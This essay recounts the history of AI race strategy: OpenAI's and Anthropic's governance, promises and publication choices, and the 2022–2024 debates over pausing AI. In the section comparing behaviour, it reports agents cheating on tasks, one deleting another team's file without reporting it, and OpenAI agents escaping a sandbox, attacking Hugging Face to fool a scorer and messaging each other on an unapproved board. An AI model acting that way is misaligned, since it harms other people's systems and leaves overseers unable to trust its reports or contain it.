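In a later email, listed among the court exhibits in The Tech Emails Files, Altman proposed that the project should build the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* adds that he wanted five people to govern the project, including Musk and himself. By November he had a more formal plan, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk. The nonprofit's board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would mention this rule. Musk already doubted the structure,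 and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

The plan to be first soon conflicted with the plan for ownership. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, said that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best results in the field every year, grow from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations were unlikely to cover that, so the founders and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company.

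They then fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, and the others refused to give one person that much power over AGI. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. Musk left in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a *capped-profit* company under the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. This resembles the windfall clause Bostrom had proposed, except that the limit applied to each investment rather than to the company's total profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap would share the benefits and weaken the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for unlimited gains.

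The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to remove him, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, replacing capped profits with ordinary shares in a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now a foundation, kept a stake of roughly a quarter and the right to appoint directors. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts the stake at about $130 billion and says a share sale is likely to increase the pressure to make money. California's attorney general approved the restructuring after winning concessions that he said would protect the charity's assets. OpenAI also dropped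 the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

Musk sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors had to consider whether the founders' early messages created such a trust. They did not decide that question, because they found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims. By then investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and the company was preparing what might be one of the largest share sales in history.

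### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

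A believable promise of this kind could make a race much safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, the leader cuts precautions only because the follower might otherwise overtake it. If the follower would rather help than compete, the leader can be as careful as it likes, even with a tiny lead.

But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough, and how likely it was to succeed. People who have spent years trying to win, and who own shares, have reasons to decide that a rival doesn't qualify. The two-year trigger is also hard to apply to a close race, because both companies might meet it at about the same time and each could expect the other to stop. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic published a matching promise.

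The Charter also explained why OpenAI promised to try to lead in AI until it found a better leader. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AI's effects, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

No one has publicly invoked the clause. The closest case was during the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors reportedly asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined.

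Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles for OpenAI and didn't mention stepping aside. He expects periods when the company will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the old promise because it could cover a joint delay by several companies, but weaker because it has no trigger and doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, takes it to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman didn't formally withdraw the Charter. He promised to be open about why the company's principles change, but gave no reason for leaving out the promise to step aside.

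His view of who should own AGI has also changed. Desmarais quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. In 2015 sharing meant that a nonprofit would own the technology for the world, but in 2026 it mostly means that everyone can use it. These differ because a company that sells access can still withdraw it, change the model or keep a stronger one for itself.

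### Anthropic's two safeguards

A group of OpenAI researchers and managers left to found Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, and several people who had worked with him on its language models. Amodei writes that he had been asking himself since about 2016 whether to work on AI. He decided that a careful company could reduce the risk from other developers' models as well as its own.

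Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the beginning. This status lets directors put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders, but it doesn't require them to, and only shareholders can sue if they neglect the public purpose. In 2023 the company therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and can eventually choose a majority of the board. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

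Desmarais reports that by April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, roughly as much as OpenAI. The company had come to need enormous amounts of outside money for the same reason OpenAI did. Nobody outside the company knows whether the trustees could hold back a profitable model against the wishes of management and investors, because no such conflict has become public.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military, its most powerful customer, unrestricted use of its models. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models. This contrasts with what happened to DeepMind's condition under Google. But Anthropic's chief executive wanted to refuse, so the episode didn't test the trust, which exists for cases in which he doesn't want to.

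### Giving away safety methods

A developer can also influence careless companies by publishing what it learns about safety and withholding what it learns about making models stronger. Rivals have less reason to skip a safety method they don't have to develop themselves, and the developer keeps the lead it needs to be careful. Anthropic stated this policy in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), explaining that it generally doesn't publish capability research because it doesn't want to speed up the field.

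OpenAI had expected almost from the start to become less open. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, in an email the company later released, that this would make sense as AI got closer. He thought everyone should share the benefits of AI, but that OpenAI didn't need to share the science. In its 2018 Charter, the company likewise said it expected to publish less research overall but more on safety, policy and standards.

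Bostrom analyzed this choice in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because their effects differ. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good for both people alive now and future generations. He thought openness about code and science was mostly beneficial in the short run, but that near the arrival of advanced AI it could narrow the gap between competitors until nobody could win while using a safety method that took time or reduced performance.

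Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and needs four months to test its system. It can finish testing and still be first. If its publications cut the lead to three months, it has to choose between finishing the tests and being first.

However, Bostrom also took into account that open science makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise the technology. Someone who mainly fears an accident has reason to want a few developers with a comfortable lead, while someone who mainly fears a dictatorship may want many developers with similar knowledge. Altman and Musk began with the fear of dictatorship, which helps to explain why they named their project OpenAI, although it soon planned to be less open.

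The Singularity Institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went furthest towards secrecy. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in November 2018 that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. MIRI was trying to understand how to build AI that people could steer, and he worried that the same understanding would help others build AI faster. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to justify each idea to outsiders.

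This policy avoids helping careless developers, but it also means the research can't help them to be safer. Outsiders also can't check secret results. MIRI dropped its main new line of research in 2020, saying it had largely failed, so nobody learned whether the benefits of secrecy would have outweighed these drawbacks.

### The method that made chatbots useful

Training on human feedback is the main test of the idea that developers can publish safety research and withhold capability research. Paul Christiano of OpenAI described the method in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. His co-authors included Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, and Legg of DeepMind, a rival company. They wanted to teach an AI goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people who repeatedly chose the better of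 two short clips. The method needed feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did.

The method spread to every major developer, as the theory of publishing predicts, but it also made models more useful. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, an earlier model more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success drew heavy investment into the race. Critics conclude that this safety method was one of the most important capability advances of the decade.

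Christiano later defended the work. He argued that other techniques could have fixed the most obvious problems with language models, so companies would soon have built similar products anyway and holding the method back would have gained little time. He may be right about the timing, but then the safety benefit was also smaller, because somebody else would probably have developed the method too.

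The same episode suggests why some safety methods spread and others don't. Rivals adopted human feedback quickly because customers liked the results. They have much less reason to adopt a test that delays a release by four months, even if its inventor explains it freely. Anthropic's later method, in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles, also saves money because it needs fewer human raters. Google researchers were soon studying similar AI feedback.

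OpenAI also published capability results while Amodei and his colleagues worked there. In January 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on *scaling laws*, which showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. This finding helped safety researchers anticipate advances, but it also showed rivals that they could build better models by spending more.

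According to *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued inside the company that it should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that the extra lead would give it time to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when researchers still considered an experiment large if it used a few dozen. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, which attracted rivals' attention. Hao concludes that no other company would have spent so much on this approach before ChatGPT proved that it was worthwhile.

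That conclusion is hard to prove, since Google had invented the underlying design and had more computers than OpenAI. But Amodei's circle brought the date forward by some amount, and any safety gains have to outweigh that acceleration.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing both safety and competition. This secrecy is hard to judge because a company that cared only about competition would have withheld the same things. Earlier, in 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that worry "misplaced", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release models step by step, as it still does.

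### The race to the top

Amodei restated the argument in November 2026, combining publishing with competition for staff, customers and reputation. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Its practices attract good researchers, so competitors have to match those practices to hire the same people. Its detailed published analyses of risk help the public and governments supervise the whole industry.

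Amodei says he encourages this by asking recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, these companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no names or dates, so outsiders can't check how often this has worked, but it is a plausible way to influence companies that compete intensely for a small number of researchers.

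Some public evidence suggests that other companies adopted safety practices like Anthropic's. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for stronger models and promised to pause if it fell behind on them. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic was not solely responsible, because the evaluation group METR had promoted the idea and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its 2023 safety summit. More recently, Anthropic gave outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei notes that the White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

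The military dispute fits Amodei's theory less well. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February 2026 instead of joining Anthropic's refusal. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Anthropic's Claude, as the theory predicts, but a single government contract can matter more to a company than many individual subscriptions. When a customer doesn't want a safeguard, competition rewards the company that agrees to leave it out.

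Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI first. That is consistent with the method, because a company can set an example without winning. He adds in a footnote that the method works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. Being ahead gives a company more influence but, as he admits, also speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz argues from the footnote that if Anthropic can pull rivals upwards from second place, or while sharing first, it has less excuse for pushing the frontier forward. He likes the recruiting method but thinks it could mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may claim to care about a practice, and the companies they reject then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, since it only sometimes accepts a commercial loss to do the right thing.

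The extra influence a company gains by leading the field would have to be large to justify the downsides of leading. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, which suggests he thinks a company can stop leading without losing its influence.

### One comparison of behaviour

If careful companies build better-behaved models, independent tests should show it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the fuller ranking, from which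 these results come:

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, which mildly supports the idea that a company's priorities affect its models. But xAI also has a founder who feared AI in the wrong hands, and its model came second to last. Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies, and the estimates are uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%.

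The order is different in other tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low cheating rate also matters commercially, because customers don't want agents that fake their work. The scores could therefore result from ordinary pressure to make a reliable product, from Anthropic's influence on OpenAI, or from both. They also concern small tasks in controlled settings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

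### When a careful newcomer reduces the risk

A simple calculation shows what founders would have to believe before starting another company. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if an existing company wins. A careful newcomer wins with probability *q*, and the risk is *c* if it does. Its entry makes the race faster and closer, which adds *d* to the risk if another company wins. The figure *d* is net of any safety the others gain from the newcomer's published work.

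Without the newcomer the total risk is *r*. With it, the total is

*qc* + (1 − *q*)(*r* + *d*)

Entry therefore helps only if

*q*(*r* − *c*) > (1 − *q*)*d*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newcomer has a 25% chance of winning, that its AI would carry a 15% risk, and that anyone else's would carry 30% if the newcomer stayed out. The left side is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, and dividing by 0.75 gives a limit on *d* of 0.05. Entry therefore reduces the total risk if it raises the others' risk from 30% to anything below 35%. If their risk rises to 32%, the total is 27.75%. If it rises to 38%, the total is 32.25%, so entry has increased the total risk even though the newcomer's AI carries half the risk its rivals' originally did.

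The limit is sensitive to the founders' estimates of their chance of winning and the risk from their AI. If their chance of winning is only 10%, the limit falls to about 0.017. It falls to the same level if their chance is 25% but their AI would carry a 25% risk. Competition may also make the newcomer less careful, since it has to keep up. If that raises *c* from 15% to 20%, the limit drops to about 0.033.

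The case for being first depends mainly on the left side of the inequality, which requires the newcomer to win. Amodei mainly argues that *d* is negative, meaning that Anthropic's example and published work do more to make rivals safer than its competition does to make them more dangerous. If he is right, Anthropic reduces the risk even if it never wins; otherwise, it needs both a good chance of winning and a much safer system to make up for the damage.

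Nobody has measured *d*, and founders have little incentive to estimate it honestly. An estimate should also account for companies founded in reaction to the newcomer or by people it trained. Altman proposed OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be first. OpenAI trained the people who founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after failing to get control of OpenAI. A 2015 calculation that counted only OpenAI and Google would have missed two of today's main competitors.

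## Calls for a pause, 2022 to 2024

### Grace on slowing down

Until 2022, few of the people who feared powerful AI tried to slow it down. Katja Grace, who led a small research group called AI Impacts, thought they had dismissed the idea without examining it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) accused them of a double standard, because they had worked for about fifteen years on designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness, yet thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI would help, but her first guess was that it "probably" would.

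Grace rejected the idea that valuable technologies are always developed without delay. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Development can also be slow without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939. These cases are good evidence that commercial value doesn't guarantee speed, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because no country expected a strep vaccine to give it power over the others.

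She also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race at all. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so each does better to build whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that any building brings a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both players 10. A player's average payoffs become:

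| | The other builds | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Now each player should do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both stay out. With these stakes, that holds when the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%, and below 45% both build.

Grace thought people would be fairly easy to persuade of the danger, since the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of destroying humanity. In this game, players who accepted that estimate would still race. But she admitted that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 200 instead of 10, both players can stay out at any risk above about 4%. Each still builds if it expects the other to, so persuading only one of them achieves nothing.

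Grace answered worries about ignorant regulators by arguing that slowing a field down takes much less understanding than steering it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that a review board could help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project. That is a fair objection to a board that has to certify designs as safe, but even a quite incompetent board can cause delay. Grace thought a delay of even a couple of years would be worthwhile, because researchers would learn more, and public opinion and relations between countries might change.

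### The six-month letter

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the developers couldn't arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules were meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

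The institute's co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. But the letter didn't define "more powerful", for instance by an amount of computing power, or specify who would decide that the new rules were good enough for training to resume.

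Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the institute eventually counted 31,810. Signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No company announced a pause, and Gizmodo (2023) described the so-called pause as "more like a firing gun". In April, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for "some time" (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). So for a while OpenAI could do roughly what the letter asked without changing its plans. Altman also complained that the letter overlooked the safety problems of the products OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. Musk launched xAI in July, less than six months after signing the letter (Fortune, 2023).

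In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main aim was to let people discuss slowing down without looking like Luddites. The letter did well by that standard. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires* (2023) listed hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. On the same page, however, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who also signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed.

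A year after the letter, the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), had more to report in *The Pause Letter*. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. But he wrote that AI companies had, if anything, sped up. It is hard to say how much of the political activity the letter caused, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed politicians.

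### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little, though he wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month pause would be better than none. He expected a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone on Earth. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that they would have to succeed on the first attempt, and that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing.

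He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wanted members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

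Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, which he denied in notes he added over the next two days. He also argued that a coalition of powerful countries could act even if some countries did not sign. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, and thought Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons by 1990. Some historians argue that the attack instead drove Iraq into a larger, secret programme.

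The article contradicts two of the main assumptions in his 2001 case for building AI first, though it doesn't go through that case. He had thought safety would be a small part of the work, but by 2023 he expected it to take decades. He had also trusted the most advanced projects to have the people most likely to solve the problem, but he now wrote that OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the work and that DeepMind had no plan. His own institute's main research had largely failed, so he no longer had a careful project to support.

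He was as doubtful about a ban as before. Grace quotes a 2022 essay in which he argued that restraint by all the leading developers would only delay disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. The falling cap on computing power is meant to deal with part of that problem. But in his notes he wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal, and that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives because he didn't think a ban was available. He took a little hope from hearing that people outside the industry often reacted to the danger by saying that maybe nobody should build such a thing.

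So he had changed his mind mainly about the alternative to a ban. In 2001 he was comparing an unlikely ban with a promising project, but in 2023 he thought the alternative was almost certain death. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% can accept much of his reasoning and still think that reducing that risk doesn't justify a greater risk of nuclear war.

### Hardware that piles up

In September 2023, people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, debated on their online forum whether to pause AI development. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) wrote that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for it. Some wanted to pause until a regulator was ready, some to pause briefly just before AI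 became dangerous, some to stop entirely, and some not to pause at all.

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, was the main opponent of a pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argued that most proposals would stop developers from training larger models but would not stop chips from improving. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that computing power at once. AI would then improve suddenly, leaving little time to find and fix mistakes in one system before the next arrived.

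This objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by only about 15% in six months, though companies could also stockpile them. Governments could avoid the jump by lifting the limits gradually. David Manheim, a policy researcher who took part in the debate, proposed relaxing the rules for one type of system at a time, as experts became confident that it was safe. Belrose had already argued that even with a gradual exit, the hardware available to developers would grow faster than it would have without a pause, and she doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule. Yudkowsky's plan avoids the problem Belrose raised by controlling the chips themselves, but it would require much more intrusive enforcement.

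### What researchers and governments could do with the time

Belrose also argued that safety researchers learn by trying methods on real systems, and that a pause would leave them with GPT-4 or something weaker to work on. She thought the field had already had one such pause, before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she considered the theories they produced useless or misleading. Her opponents replied that a model trained to behave well might be hiding other goals, so good behaviour was poor evidence that the newer methods worked.

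Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, asking what anyone would have done with the extra time when models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them. But the few alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

Amodei's argument also leaves out half of what the pause was for. The letter called for regulators, independent auditors, oversight of large computing clusters and liability laws, and a government can start on all of these without a stronger model. Tegmark told Albergotti that politicians were slower than the technology industry and needed a chance to catch up. Amodei now partly agrees, since he cites time for public deliberation as one benefit of slowing down.

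The AI Act shows how slow lawmaking can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Parliament passed it almost three years later, after lawmakers had added rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. A six-month pause would have covered about a sixth of that time. Extra time also doesn't help if governments waste it or change their minds. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it. Amodei's objection is therefore strong against a six-month pause for safety experiments, but weak against several years of slower progress while governments develop the ability to supervise AI.

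A commentary published by the National University of Singapore treats Anthropic's own call for a pause as serious but asks a version of his old question: "a pause toward what, exactly?"

### Who stops and who carries on

Belrose expected that if only some countries paused, the least careful researchers would join laboratories elsewhere, often by working remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and other governments would invest heavily to overtake the countries that had paused. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expressed a similar worry about badly designed regulation. If it had so many loopholes that compliance was in effect voluntary, people who feared AI might leave the field while everyone else raced ahead.

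Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, accepted much of this. He wrote that a halt by one company or country wouldn't be credible and would help the least responsible developers. He said he couldn't support any concrete pause proposed at the time, because nobody had clear criteria for a pause or a way to monitor it. He suggested that countries immediately pass laws that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. In the meantime, governments would register large models, learn to monitor them and negotiate the body's powers. The laws would give the negotiators a deadline, but Belrose doubted that enough countries would ever join.

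Alexander pointed out that a country can start negotiating without any disadvantage and sign only if enough others do. Tegmark thought China had its own reason to agree, since the Communist Party would be terrified of a company whose superintelligence could overthrow it. Grace added that if only China is keeping America from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. These are good reasons to talk, but they leave open how either side would know that the other had stopped.

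The leader in AI development could also pause alone and resume before its rivals catch up. In Alexander's example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can stop for just under two years and still finish first. This requires knowing how close the danger is and how large the lead is, and Alexander admitted that people might know neither.

### The power to enforce a pause

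Belrose opposed a global pause even if one was possible. She feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. The danger grows as chips and training methods improve. A government can watch a few enormous data centres, but if people could one day train a dangerous model on a laptop, it would have to watch everybody.

Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work. He thought people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their own laptops. Manheim likewise argued that no arms treaty had yet produced a global tyranny. These replies are persuasive about treaties in general, but Alexander's also suggests that a pause might not last, since it would end if governments gave up before enforcement became oppressive.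 He expected a total stop to gain a few decades at best.

Other participants worried that a temporary pause might never end. Alexander reports Matthew Barnett's argument that supposedly temporary moratoria, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, had become permanent. Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause, wanted a long one that would last until alignment research succeeded or effective rules were in place, and she thought people should also consider that alignment might never succeed. Alexander found a permanent stop frightening. He put the risk of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he saw at least a 50% chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century without AI, perhaps from engineered diseases. He was still willing to try a short pause or one tied to regulation.

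Quintin Pope, another participant, feared that AI itself would centralise power, because machines can be more loyal to a dictator or a company than people are. He opposed rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few supposedly safer companies. A licensing system could concentrate AI in this way, though stopping frontier training wouldn't necessarily do so.

### Three earlier restraints

People in the forum debate often argued from history. One commenter, Gerald Monroe, said the spread of nuclear weapons proved that countries won't give up a powerful technology. Manheim answered that arms treaties had kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, and cited bans on human cloning and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The pause letter also lists cloning as a precedent, and Grace mentions the 1975 Asilomar conference on *recombinant DNA* (DNA spliced together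 from different organisms).

The moratorium on recombinant DNA began before that conference. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or inserting genes from animal viruses into them. They feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, its members knew one another, and a researcher who ignored the request would have struggled to publish. There is no well-known case of anyone breaking the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on rules that matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them within a few years, as the work turned out to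 be safer than many had feared.

This is the closest precedent for the 2023 letter, since researchers stopped briefly to write safety rules. But most of the biologists worked in universities on public money, and no company stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting. The biologists could also test whether their fears were justified on a small scale, behind physical barriers. AI researchers can also isolate a model, though this gets harder as the model gets better at escaping.

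Governments did the most to stop human reproductive cloning. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, but the United States still has no federal ban. There are no international inspectors, so countries rely on criminal law, fertility clinic licensing and the disgrace a doctor would face. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but almost 30 years after Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

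That is an impressive record for such loose enforcement, but the temptation to clone people is small. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, few parents want a clone, and a country that allows cloning gains no lead over its rivals. A related taboo didn't hold completely. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The authorities could punish him and discourage imitators because his experiment affected only a few people. An uncontrollable AI, once released, might leave no one alive to punish its developers.

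Biological weapons, which Joy used as his main precedent, are the clearest failure. The United States gave them up in 1969, and other countries promised to do so by joining the 1972 convention. The convention had no inspectors, so a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The secret Soviet programme grew until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that seemed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted to the programme in 1992.

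The biological weapons ban did restrain most of its members, and AI would in some ways be easier to monitor. A vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory, but Tegmark noted that the largest AI data centres use megawatts of electricity and are visible from space. Cheating on an AI ban would matter far more, however. The Soviet Union gained little from its secret weapons because germs are hard to use in war without harming one's own side, whereas a country that secretly trained a much more capable AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage within months. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating much faster than in the Soviet case, where it took 17 years for a defector to expose the programme.

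## Governments join the race, 2024 to 2026

### From a careful company to a careful country

Until 2024, people who wanted a careful builder to develop advanced AI first mostly had a company or research group in mind. McGinnis had argued in 2010 that the builder should be a country, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought that idea to a much wider audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the first country with superintelligence would have complete military dominance.

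Aschenbrenner's example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a billion automated scientists could create a gap that large within a few years. A lead of one to three years might then be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, and if AI improved itself very quickly, a few months might be enough.

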